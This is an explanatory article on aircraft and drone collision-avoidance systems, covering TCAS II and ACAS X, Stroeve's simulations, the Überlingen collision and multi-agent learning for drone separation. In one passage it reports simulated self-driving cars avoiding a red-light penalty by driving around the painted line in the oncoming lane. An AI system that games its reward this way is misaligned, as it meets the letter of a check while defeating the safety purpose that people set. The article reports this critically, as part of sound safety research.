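A collision-avoidance unit estimates the time until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. At cruising altitude it acts when 35 seconds remain, and at low altitude when 15 remain. Two airliners closing at 900 knots reach the 35-second limit when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart. In a slow overtake, this formula alone would trigger action far too late, because aircraft closing at 30 knots would be less than a third of a nautical mile apart when 35 seconds remained. The rules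 therefore add a fixed minimum distance. A similar test applies to altitude. As the FAA explains, the unit issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory, only if the horizontal and vertical tests both indicate a threat.

The unit chooses a direction by calculating the effect of a climb and of a descent. It assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then reaches 1,500 feet a minute, which moves the aircraft about 700 feet within 35 seconds. If the other aircraft is on course to pass 200 feet above, descending would leave about 900 feet between them and climbing about 500, so the unit chooses the descent. It then selects the mildest instruction that gives enough distance, which may be to level off. The unit keeps checking the result and can instruct the pilot to climb or descend faster, or to reverse direction, if the encounter develops differently.

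When both aircraft have TCAS II, each unit makes these calculations from slightly different measurements, and both could choose to climb. To prevent this, a unit that has chosen a direction sends the other a message ruling out the same one. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment. The unit with the higher transponder address, which is unique to each aircraft, then reverses its choice. This process needs no ground station, but the messages coordinate only the advice and carry no information about whether the pilots will follow it.

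### Computed tables in ACAS X

The designers of ACAS Xa did not write rules for when to climb. They wrote a model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, along with a list of penalties. A near collision carries a very large penalty, while disturbing the pilots or reversing an earlier instruction carries a smaller one. A computer then found the advice with the lowest expected total penalty for each situation, using dynamic programming, a method that starts from the end of a problem and works backwards:

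Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here, s is the situation (the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds and the time left), a is a possible piece of advice, and c is the penalty for giving it now. P is the probability that the situation becomes s′ one step later, and the last term is the lowest expected penalty from there on. At the moment of closest approach, the computer only has to check whether there is a near collision. It then calculates the earlier values from those, working backwards one step at a time.

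Suppose a near collision costs 1,000 points and an alert costs 1. If waiting leaves a 0.05% chance of a near collision and an alert would cut it to 0.01%, waiting costs 0.5 points on average and alerting costs 1.1, so the table entry is to wait. A few seconds later the chances might be 0.5% and 0.1%. Waiting now costs 5 points and alerting 2, so the entry changes to an alert. The timing follows from the penalties and probabilities, with no 35-second rule. (These numbers are only illustrative. The real list of penalties is much longer.)

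In flight, the unit looks up values in tables rather than calculating them. Since its sensors are imperfect, it estimates how likely each of several situations is and weights the values accordingly. Further rules ensure that two units give opposite advice, as in TCAS II. According to Stroeve, the published standard for ACAS Xa defines 362 algorithms but omits the model and penalties behind the 80 megabytes of tables. An avionics company can therefore reproduce the advice exactly but cannot trace the reasons for the values that produce it.

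ACAS Xu can also advise turns. Its designers optimised vertical and horizontal advice separately because the combined problem was too large, so the combined advice may not be the best in three dimensions. Its tables take up five gigabytes, and researchers have trained neural networks to approximate them in less memory.

Whether these systems count as AI depends on the definition. Dynamic programming is closely related to reinforcement learning, but it calculates the best policy from a model that people supply, whereas reinforcement learning usually finds a policy by trial and error. Stroeve points out that EASA's definition is broad enough to include even TCAS II, because it covers technology that generates recommendations for goals set by people. If AI means only a trained model or computed optimisation, ACAS X qualifies but TCAS II does not.

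Neither system learns in flight, but the development of ACAS X resembled training in that designers tested the optimised tables in simulated encounters, judged the results, adjusted the penalties and optimised again. The advice ACAS X gives therefore depends partly on which simulations they used and how they measured success.

### Small errors inside the loop

Stroeve's model represents each aircraft in an encounter with its own closed loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's positions with some error, collision-avoidance units turn those measurements into advice, and pilots respond after a delay. Their manoeuvres change the positions that the sensors measure next. The two loops affect each other because each unit tracks the other aircraft and restricts the other unit's choice of direction.

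Official studies of collision avoidance have mostly simulated each encounter once with perfect sensors, noted the vertical distance at which the aircraft pass, and only then added a random altitude error. At 12,000 feet, the combined error for two aircraft has a standard deviation of about 76 feet, so if a simulated pair passes 700 feet apart, the error will almost never turn the result into a near collision. This method assumes that the collision-avoidance systems would have given the same advice with the error as without it.

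To test that assumption, Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters: one with straight flight paths, one with turns, one with changes in vertical speed, and one with both. In every encounter, the two aircraft were on course for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), defined here as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They flew at 250 to 300 knots and met at about 12,000 feet. For the runs with random errors, Stroeve simulated each encounter 20 times, or a million runs per set. The sets represent types of manoeuvre, not the mix of traffic in any real airspace, so the results can't be used to estimate how often airliners nearly collide.

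In one encounter, two aircraft with ACAS Xa were both descending, and only one pilot followed the system's advice. With perfect sensors, that pilot was instructed to keep descending and, five seconds later, to climb instead. The aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. In a run with small sensor errors, the second instruction was to descend faster, and the aircraft had a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Adding a 76-foot error to the 1,376-foot separation would not have predicted the NMAC.

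A similar split appeared in other straight encounters where one pilot did not respond and at least one of the 20 runs ended in an NMAC. The aircraft usually passed either less than 200 feet apart or much further apart, with a second peak near 1,000 feet for TCAS II and 1,300 feet for ACAS Xa. An error of a few dozen feet could change the next instruction and so determine which outcome occurred. The systems are therefore unstable in these encounters, in the sense that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the result.

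Stroeve then compared the two ways of treating altitude errors. The table shows how much the estimated NMAC probability rose when the errors were included in the loop instead of being added afterwards, with both pilots responding in the standard way.

| Type of encounter | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
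| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The 63% increase starts from a very low base. In Stroeve's 2023 study, the source of these statistics, the estimate for ACAS Xa in turning encounters rose from 40 to 66 NMACs per million, while the estimate for TCAS II rose from 1,960 to 2,070. ACAS Xa was still about 30 times safer in these encounters, even though the older method had underestimated its risk by a larger proportion. The size of the increase is also uncertain. When Stroeve also included errors in distance and direction, the increase for ACAS Xa in turning encounters was only about 35%, which is within the range that chance could explain.

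Stroeve's tentative explanation is that the designers tuned ACAS Xa using simulations that added altitude errors only after generating the advice. The optimisation may then have favoured advice that scored well under this method but less well when errors affected the advice itself. TCAS II has more general rules, which engineers did not tune in such detail, so they were less likely to be fitted to a flaw in the tests. Machine-learning engineers call this problem overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does worse on other data.

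The explanation is plausible but unproven. Stroeve did not test it directly, which would mean repeating the optimisation with errors inside the loop and seeing whether the gap closes. The study also used a development version of ACAS Xa, not the latest one. ACAS Xa is an optimised table, not a model trained on examples, so the result doesn't show that trained policies would have the same weakness. Still, it is a good reason to test any tuned policy with a simulator other than the one its designers used.

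These results do not mean that airlines should keep TCAS II. A 2022 EUROCONTROL validation, which Stroeve also discusses, found that ACAS Xa reduced risk compared with TCAS II by 16% to 24% when pilots followed the advice and by 47% when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer instructions. The risk estimates used the older treatment of altitude errors, but the correction would have to be large to erase the whole advantage.

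Stroeve's comparison omits an important case, encounters between an aircraft with TCAS II and one with ACAS Xa, because both aircraft always carried the same system. Many encounters would be mixed in this way during a changeover. The coordination messages would still require advisories in opposite directions, but the two systems may alert and reverse at different times.

### Pilots matter more than the choice of system

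The pilots made a much larger difference than sensor errors or the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. The next table shows NMACs per million for the turning encounters, this time with all sensor errors included.

| How the pilots respond | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow every instruction with standard timing | 2,080 | 47 |
| Both follow every instruction, but timing and strength vary | 2,340 | 282 |
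| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring the first instruction, but may follow a later one | 3,890 | 3,140 |
| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring the first instruction and then ignores the rest | 13,400 | 11,900 |

When pilots respond with perfect regularity, ACAS Xa has 44 times fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS II. Ordinary variation in the timing and strength of their responses multiplies the ACAS Xa rate by six but raises the TCAS II rate by only an eighth. If pilots may ignore the first instruction and follow a later one, the ACAS Xa rate is only about a fifth lower than the TCAS II rate. In encounters that combine turns with changes in vertical speed, ACAS Xa does slightly worse than TCAS II under all three of the more variable pilot models.

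Part of the bottom row follows from the assumptions. If each pilot independently ignores all advice 10% of the time, neither pilot responds in 1% of encounters. Every pair was on course for an NMAC, so these encounters account for 10,000 NMACs per million, which no avoidance logic could prevent.

A 10% rate of pilots not following instructions looks more optimistic than pessimistic. A European analysis of 1,176 instructions, cited in the 2023 study, found that eight seconds after an initial instruction, pilots had not followed it or had gone the opposite way in 10% of cases. For instructions to climb or descend, the share was 27%. American data from around 20 large airports suggested that pilots responded to only 62% of initial climb or descend instructions. Pilots sometimes have good reasons for not following an instruction, such as being able to see the other aircraft.

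A comparison that assumes perfectly obedient pilots can greatly exaggerate the benefit of a new avoidance policy. An autopilot that flies the manoeuvre itself, which some Airbus aircraft already have, would remove much of the variation in how pilots respond.

### Drones that cannot get past each other

ACAS Xu also provides "remain well clear" guidance, which begins a few minutes before a possible collision and shows the remote pilot which headings and vertical speeds to avoid. The pilot must then choose one of the remaining options, often after consulting a controller. Unlike the last-minute instructions, this guidance is not coordinated between aircraft.

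Stroeve simulated pairs of drones at about 8,000 feet, with the simulated pilot strictly following the guidance. In the simplest cases, only one drone manoeuvred, the one that had to give way under the normal right-of-way rules. When two drones flying at 110 knots met at a right angle, the one giving way swerved left and right three times, passed in front of the other, and flew 5.1 kilometres further than planned.

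When two drones met at an angle of 45 degrees and equal speeds, the manoeuvring drone never got past the other. It turned away until the guidance allowed its planned course again, then turned back into the same conflict, repeating the cycle in what is called a livelock. Equal speed seems to be the main cause, because a drone flying alongside another at the same speed doesn't get ahead of it before turning back. When Stroeve made the manoeuvring drone faster, it got past, but with a detour of 10.6 kilometres.

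If both drones followed the guidance in the 45-degree encounter, they pushed each other further and further off course, and neither reached its destination. Both had the same equipment, so building every system to one standard does not rule out this kind of failure.

An earlier paper, *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024), found similar behaviour when drones could also move vertically. In one encounter, a climbing drone and a descending one passed each other when the pilots usually took 14.5 seconds to respond, including time to consult a controller. With a delay of 4.5 seconds, the drones entered a livelock and together flew about 16 kilometres further than planned before the simulation ended.

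Faster reactions are sometimes better. Stroeve and colleagues simulated 72 encounters and counted the runs in which guidance or instructions continued for more than two minutes after the drones should have passed. When pilots followed the guidance both horizontally and vertically, with sensor errors included, this happened in 6.5% of runs with the short delay and 11.3% with the long one. It never happened when the pilots manoeuvred only vertically. The outcome depends on the combination of geometry, delay and guidance, so it is hard to predict from any one of them.

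In the livelock encounter, random sensor errors disrupted the regular back-and-forth enough for the drones to get past each other in seven of ten runs. Assuming perfect sensors had made ACAS Xa look safer than it was, but in this case it made the system look worse. A tester who leaves out sensor errors therefore can't know in advance whether the results will be too favorable or too unfavorable.

The livelocks also depend heavily on how the simulated pilot behaves. This pilot turns back towards the planned course as soon as the guidance permits, does not learn from earlier attempts, and never tries to pass behind the other drone. A human pilot would probably notice the pattern after a few swerves, and a controller could have one drone hold its heading. Stroeve and colleagues left out controllers' instructions and right-of-way rules, and they say that such endless manoeuvring would be unacceptable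 in real operations. The simulations therefore do not predict how often human-piloted drones would get stuck.

But in an earlier experiment that Stroeve and colleagues cite, some real remote pilots made related mistakes, such as returning to their route too soon or choosing a poor manoeuvre. Right-of-way rules don't fully solve the problem either. They often don't cover encounters where one drone is climbing and the other descending, and the 45-degree livelock occurred even when only one drone gave way. An autopilot that followed the guidance strictly would behave much like the simulated pilot, with no human to break the pattern.

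The problem stems partly from the design of ACAS Xu, whose designers optimised the tables for avoiding collisions and then derived the longer-range guidance from them. The system has no information about where the drone is supposed to go, so it cannot advise on how to return to its route without causing another conflict. Stroeve and colleagues suggest adding the planned routes of both aircraft and coordinating the advice. A learned policy rewarded for reaching its destination might avoid this problem, but it would need separate testing in encounters with a different policy.

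### When the controller and the equipment disagree

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS II units, which gave them opposite instructions, as intended, but could not take account of an instruction from the ground.

The two aircraft were at 36,000 feet, under the control of one man in Zurich. His colleague was resting, which managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Because of a late arrival at another airport, he had to move between two screens about three metres apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him. The last 50 seconds went as follows, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*:

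| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | | |
| 21:34:56 | | TCAS: "climb". The commander has just ordered a descent | TCAS: "descend". The crew complies |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction to descend | Crew continues to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
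| 21:35:19 | Occupied at the other screen | | Crew reports its TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know what advisories the TCAS units had issued, and the units had no information about his instruction. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories.

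The Tupolev crew's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, though another passage said to follow its instructions even when they conflicted with the controller's. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to obey TCAS. Each crew followed its own training, and their combined actions led to the fatal collision.

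Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, named two immediate causes in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004): the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS instruction. The report also identified deeper causes, including incomplete and partly contradictory rules on how to use TCAS, which left unsettled whether the TCAS instruction or the controller's should prevail. The bureau judged that the aviation system as a whole had not integrated TCAS properly.

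A near-collision in January 2001 had served as a warning. A controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then issued a climb advisory, but the crew kept descending. A DC-10 on a crossing path was also descending, as its own TCAS had advised. The 747 dived at the last moment to pass below the DC-10, and nine people on board were seriously injured.

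After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) strengthened its rules to make the order of priority explicit. The new rules took effect in November 2003 and stress that pilots must follow a resolution advisory and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. In May 2004, according to the FAA, the BFU called for training to give crews confidence in the equipment, and for a data link to show controllers what TCAS had advised. The link would help controllers avoid contradicting TCAS in the first place, rather than leaving pilots to resolve the conflict by the priority rule.

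These accidents involved no trained or optimised software, so they provide no evidence on whether such software is more or less reliable than written rules. The conflict over priority could arise with either. Any new conflict-resolution tool on the ground adds another source of instructions that can contradict TCAS.

Engineers also changed TCAS itself. Version 7.1, published in 2008, can detect when two aircraft are climbing or descending together because one crew has not followed its instruction. It can then reverse the advice so that the complying crew goes the other way. In a case like Überlingen, the Boeing would get an instruction to climb while the Tupolev continued down.

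A reversal helps if the other pilot is not going to comply, but it can increase the danger if that pilot is only slow. Stroeve simulated an encounter between two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa, which also uses reversals. The system instructed one pilot to keep descending and the other to level off. When the second pilot did nothing, the first aircraft switched to a climb and the two passed 450 feet apart. In another run, the second pilot levelled off late, just as the units reversed their advice. By then the first aircraft was climbing towards the second, and the encounter ended in an NMAC.

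## When separately trained systems share the same airspace

Two TCAS II units can coordinate opposite manoeuvres because both follow one published standard for the messages they exchange. Delivery drones will have to keep apart well before collision avoidance activates, and no comparable standard covers that stage. A company can train its own separation policy in a simulator and keep it secret, so its drones may first encounter drones using a competitor's policy in flight. Most of what researchers know about such encounters comes from simulations, some of which model cars or games rather than aircraft.

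### How a fleet learns to keep apart

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-makers in the same simulated world. In the usual set-up, which *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025) describes for air taxis, each aircraft observes only part of the traffic. Its policy turns what it observes into a probability for each possible action. A delivery drone, for example, might observe its speed, its distance to the next crossing and the same figures for nearby drones, then slow down, hold speed or speed up. Its reward, the score that guides its training, falls sharply when another drone comes too close and slightly with every second of delay.

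The number of nearby drones keeps changing, but a simple neural network takes a fixed number of inputs. According to *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026), an early separation policy with inputs for ten aircraft could not handle more than ten. Newer policies use attention, a method in which the network learns how much weight to give each neighbour, however many there are.

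A developer who controls every aircraft can train them together. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), for example, trained a single policy on the pooled experience of all aircraft and gave each aircraft an identical copy. Competing companies would more likely pool experience only within their own fleets. With two such fleets, fleet 1's average score J₁(π₁, π₂) depends on both fleets' policies, but the company that runs fleet 1 can change only its own policy, π₁.

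Learning is harder when several systems learn at the same time. Suppose fleet 1 learns to slow down 600 metres before a crossing because fleet 2's drones usually speed up there. If fleet 2 is meanwhile learning to slow down, fleet 1's experience becomes out of date, and the same action has a different result. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, and a learning method can fail in one even when the problem is easy. In *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community* (2025), several simulated cars learned at the same time which route to take, and only two of the algorithms tested found the obvious solution.

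### Two conventions at one crossing

Suppose an eastbound and a northbound drone reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. If only one goes, it loses nothing and the one that waits loses one point for the delay. If both wait, each loses three points, because they still have to settle which goes first. If both go, they nearly collide and each loses 100. The eastbound drone's score comes first in each cell.

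| | Northbound goes | Northbound waits |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound goes | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| Eastbound waits | −1, 0 | −3, −3 |

Two policies are in equilibrium if neither side could raise its own score by changing its policy alone:

J₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ J₁(π₁, π₂\*) for every π₁, and J₂(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ J₂(π₁\*, π₂) for every π₂

When the eastbound drone goes and the northbound one waits, neither can improve its score by changing its action alone. The northbound drone's score would drop from −1 to −100 if it also went, and the eastbound drone's would drop from 0 to −3 if it also waited. This is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each drone goes at random about 3% of the time, which is a poor outcome because both drones wait in 94% of encounters. The scores do not favour east over north, so chance events early in training can decide which equilibrium a fleet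 reaches.

Now suppose fleet A has learned that the drone on the left goes first, while fleet B has learned that the drone on the right goes first. The eastbound drone approaches from the northbound drone's left, so it counts as the drone on the left.

| Eastbound drone | Northbound drone | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | Fleet A | Eastbound goes, northbound waits |
| Fleet B | Fleet B | Northbound goes, eastbound waits |
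| Fleet A | Fleet B | Both go |
| Fleet B | Fleet A | Both wait |

Each fleet is faultless on its own, however long a tester watches it. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, call a collection of mutually compatible strategies a convention. Researchers detect clashing conventions with cross-play, which takes two pairs of policies, each trained together, and swaps the partners:

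XP(π, ρ) = ½ · [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

The eastbound and northbound policies are π₁ and π₂ from one training run and ρ₁ and ρ₂ from another, and J is the average score per drone. For fleets A and B, the average is ½ · (−100 − 3) = −51.5 in cross-play and −0.5 in self-play, where each fleet meets only itself.

The example exaggerates how rigid a policy is, because real drones would observe each other again a few seconds later and could change their actions. But arbitrary conventions do arise in practice. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), self-play often produces conventions that work only among agents trained together.

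A learned convention can also contradict the law. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no examples of human driving. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. None collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, the opposite of what a driver following the traffic code would expect. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one encounter.

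An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) illustrates how often AI systems can fail to coordinate when their conventions conflict. The researchers trained one language model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now old, and the researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the result is little evidence of how often separately trained systems would end up with opposite conventions.

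### Two delivery fleets near Dallas

Sharifi and colleagues studied a situation closer to the one that drone companies will face. They simulated two companies delivering packages over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Each company flew ten drones on two of four fixed routes, all about 10.3 kilometres long. At each of two merging points, a route from one company joined a route from the other, and all four routes passed through one intersection. Every three seconds, each drone could slow down, hold its speed or speed up, but it could not turn or change altitude.

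Passing within 100 metres of another drone counted as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which carried a one-point penalty and removed both drones from the simulation. Distances between 100 and 500 metres carried a smaller penalty of at most a tenth of a point, and reaching the destination earned a tenth of a point. The reward included no rule about which drone should go first. Each company trained its policy only on its own drones' experience, while the other company's drones flew and learned in the same simulation.

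In the main comparison, one company had stronger drones, which could fly at 45 metres per second instead of 30, accelerate faster, and detect traffic at 1,000 metres instead of 750. Sharifi and colleagues also wrote a rule-based policy for comparison and tried to make it a good one, for example by having it consider traffic on merging routes. They trained with five random seeds (different random starting points) and ran 300 evaluation episodes. In the last row of the table, the learned policy flew the stronger drones when the two fleets were unequal.

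| Policies of the two companies | NMACs per episode, unequal drones | NMACs per episode, equal drones |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based and rule-based | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Learned and learned | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Learned and rule-based | 0.006 | 0.14 |

The two learned policies' rewards levelled off after about 1,200 of 2,500 training episodes, which Sharifi and colleagues take as a sign of equilibrium. A stricter test would freeze one company's policy, retrain the other from scratch, and check whether the retrained policy earns a higher reward than before.

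In the unequal learned pairing, about three quarters of the remaining NMACs were between the two companies. The routes explain part of this, because the merging points always bring the companies together. But the rule-based policies flew the same routes, and only a third of their NMACs were between companies. Replacing rules with learning cut NMACs within a company from 0.50 to 0.05 per episode, but those between companies only from 0.25 to 0.15. With equal drones, the figure for NMACs between companies barely moved, from 0.30 to 0.26. The policies had learned to deal with copies of themselves much better than with each other. (The paper is inconsistent about where the remaining NMACs happened. Its table puts them all at the intersection, while its text puts most of them at the merging points.)

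The safest pairing combined a learned policy with a rule-based one. Its rate of 0.006 corresponds to only about two NMACs in 300 episodes, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a rate of 0.22 corresponds to about 66. The gap probably arose because the rule-based fleet never changed during training, which gave the learner a stationary environment, though Sharifi and colleagues did not test this. Training a new policy against a frozen learned one would show whether the advantage comes from the partner's rules or from the partner staying fixed.

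An episode with two learned policies contained 20 flights averaging 8.1 minutes, or about 2.7 flight hours. The rate of 0.22 NMACs per episode is therefore roughly 0.08 per flight hour, or one every 12 hours. That would be far too high in service, but the simulation was not meant to forecast real operations. Sharifi and colleagues deliberately sent dense traffic through bottlenecks, and the drones had no separate collision-avoidance layer, which would probably have prevented many of these encounters. The differences between the pairings are more informative than the rates themselves.

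### Which fleet bears the delay

When both policies were learned, the stronger drones took 7.23 minutes on average and the weaker ones 8.94. Sharifi and colleagues calculate fairness as

F = 1 − |T₁ − T₂| ÷ max(T₁, T₂)

where T₁ and T₂ are the two fleets' average mission times. This gives about 81%, and they conclude that the equilibrium favours the company with stronger drones.

The times do not really support that conclusion, because the weaker drones are also slower. On an empty route at top speed, the stronger drones would need 3.8 minutes and the weaker ones 5.7, or 49% longer. In traffic, the weaker drones took only 24% longer. Compared with the empty-route times, the stronger fleet lost 3.4 minutes per flight and the weaker one 3.2, so traffic delayed the two about equally. A better measure of fairness would compare each fleet's time in shared airspace with its time when flying alone.

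The test with identical drones gives clearer evidence of unfairness. When a learned fleet shared the airspace with a rule-based fleet, its flights took 5.46 minutes, compared with 5.02 for the rule-based fleet. Since the routes were also about equally long, the 26-second difference probably comes from the policies. The learned policy seems to have adapted to the rule-based one, which did not adapt in return.

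This could give companies an incentive to field policies that never yield and let their competitors learn to accommodate them. In the crossing example, a drone that always goes scores 0 against a partner that has learned to wait, but if two companies field such drones, both drones go.

Flights also took longer with learned policies. With equal drones, two learned fleets needed about 7.5 minutes per flight, compared with 5.05 for two rule-based fleets. When a learned fleet was paired with a rule-based one, both reached their destinations sooner and with fewer NMACs than two learned fleets did. Sharifi and colleagues nonetheless describe two learned policies as more efficient than the mixed pairing, because they earned a higher reward. The rule-based policy often adjusted its speed unnecessarily.

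### Meeting an unfamiliar partner

The learned policies in this study adapted to their partners during training and were then evaluated with those same partners. The results therefore don't show that either policy would be safe with a partner it hadn't trained with, or with a new version of its old partner. Five training runs produce five policies for each company and 25 possible pairings, of which only five trained together. Evaluating the other 20 would have tested the policies with unfamiliar partners, using little computation and no further training.

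Researchers on automated driving have tested how learned policies perform with different partners, and the results are encouraging. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), policies from five independent training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a learned policy had no collisions in 500 test scenarios when the surrounding cars used equilibrium policies, and none when they followed a standard rule-based driver model. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that policies trained by very large-scale self-play can cope with unfamiliar partners.

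Separately trained systems may therefore learn conventions that clash, but they won't necessarily. Coordination may be easier for cars than for drones, because lanes and junctions give every driver the same cues about who should move, and open air has fewer such cues. Training with varied partners probably helps too. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car its own randomly chosen priorities, so that some put avoiding collisions above all else and others gave it little weight.

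Even so, their cars relied too heavily on others to cooperate. In one test, a car tried to overtake while a car controlled by different software approached from the other direction. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the situation. Cars that gave the least weight to avoiding collisions were involved in 49% of them, although only about a fifth of all pairs would include such a car. The other car's caution made little difference. If the same holds in the air, one careless operator could raise the risk for all the others, and they could do little about it by improving their own policies.

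Few studies have examined more than two independently developed policies at once. In *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested teams of three drones that had to catch two faster ones. One drone ran the policy under test, and its two teammates ran policies from a pool of four that it had not met in training. Methods trained with a fixed team succeeded in at most 40% of runs. The best method, which kept adding new partners during training, succeeded in 82%, with a collision rate of 14%.

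When the obstacles were also in unfamiliar places, the best method's success rate fell to 44% and its collision rate rose to 55%. A policy that handles new partners in familiar surroundings may fail when both change, as they would if a company expanded into a new city. The collision rates do not apply to keeping aircraft separated, because a chase rewards drones for getting close.

Even policies that can adapt to any partner can get stuck waiting for each other. Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a simulated manufacturing task with several equally good ways to divide the work. One existing method scored 88 out of 100 with partners that stuck to one plan, but only 9 with partners that could switch between several, because each agent kept waiting for the other to commit.

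Their own method, trained with partners of varying flexibility, scored 83 with both kinds of partner. In tasks where some plans are better than others, it tries a better plan for a few steps and gives way if the partner does not follow. In a simple matching game, it tried this for three to six steps with an inflexible partner, while most other methods gave way within one to three. The delay matters little in a game, but a step in Sharifi and colleagues' simulation lasts three seconds, and a drone flying at 45 metres per second covers 400 to 800 metres in three to six steps. It would cross much of its sensing range before it could tell which drone was going first.

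### Remedies and their costs

A common right-of-way rule would settle the crossing example by choosing one equilibrium for everyone. Crewed aircraft already have such a rule. When two converge, the one with the other on its right normally gives way. But the rule is written for pairs, and if three drones converge from directions 120 degrees apart, each has another on its right and all three must give way. The rule can also be unfair, because a company whose depot lies west of a busy northbound route would have to wait at every crossing.

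Policies also have to learn the rule. Sisask and colleagues gave their cars no reward for yielding at stop lines, and the cars apparently ignored the lines. Such a reward is hard to add because the researchers have not yet found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded. Some cars also avoided the penalty for running red lights by driving around the painted line in the oncoming lane.

Drones could instead share their planned movements. In *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, Sabet (2026) designed a system in which each drone broadcasts its position and short-term plan ten times a second. Drones send separate messages to propose a manoeuvre, commit to it, cancel it or report that it is complete. Commitments expire after a short time, so a drone that misses a cancellation does not rely on the old commitment indefinitely. Sabet fitted radios to six drones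 and used simulation to extend the results to much denser traffic.

At 50 drones per square kilometre, 82% to 85% of messages reached the neighbouring drones, but at 250 only 31% did. Under the worst simulated radio conditions, three quarters of messages arrived too late to use, even at the lowest density. Drones then had to leave wider margins and rely more on last-resort avoidance. At 150 drones per square kilometre, going from good to very bad radio conditions cut completed flights from 853 to 507 an hour. Shared intentions are therefore least reliable in dense traffic, where drones need them most. The coordinating drones used the same family of control software, so the tests do not show whether competing policies would respond to a commitment in the same way.

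Shared data can also be wrong. If interference corrupts satellite navigation, a drone may have false positions for itself and its neighbours at the same time. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026) proposes training policies against the worst errors of this kind. This should help with bad data, but not when another aircraft follows a different convention.

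Sharing plans before take-off avoids the split-second timing but creates a race between companies to file first. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) examines a system in which drone service providers check each new flight against a common picture of the airspace. If a competitor files a flight during the check, the picture is out of date and the provider has to start again, which happens more often as traffic increases. The first-come, first-served rule also favours the company with the fastest connection.

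Companies could train their policies together without revealing them, by connecting to a common simulator. Sharifi and colleagues did something similar, and each training run took only about seven hours. The larger burden would come afterwards, since every update or new competitor could require all the companies to retrain, test and seek approval again. Giving every drone the same policy would prevent conflicts between conventions, but one fault could then affect every fleet at once, a common-cause failure.

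A less demanding option is for companies to agree only on a training method. One such method, Other-Play, discourages policies from relying on arbitrary choices. In training for the crossing, it would sometimes show one of the drones a mirror image of the situation. "Left goes first" would then fail, and the policy would have to use a cue that is the same in the mirror image, such as which drone is closer to the crossing. An exact tie would still need another rule, such as TCAS II's comparison of transponder addresses.

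Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, used a cooperative card game to test whether Other-Play still works when programmers implement it differently, varying details such as the type of neural network and the learning schedule. Policies from different implementations scored 4.85 on average when paired, almost the same as the 4.89 for separately trained policies from one implementation. The researchers had already discarded half of their 22 implementations because they performed poorly even with their own partners. The result is encouraging for companies that can agree on a method, but a card game is very different from air traffic, and nobody has yet shown that companies using different methods would coordinate as well.

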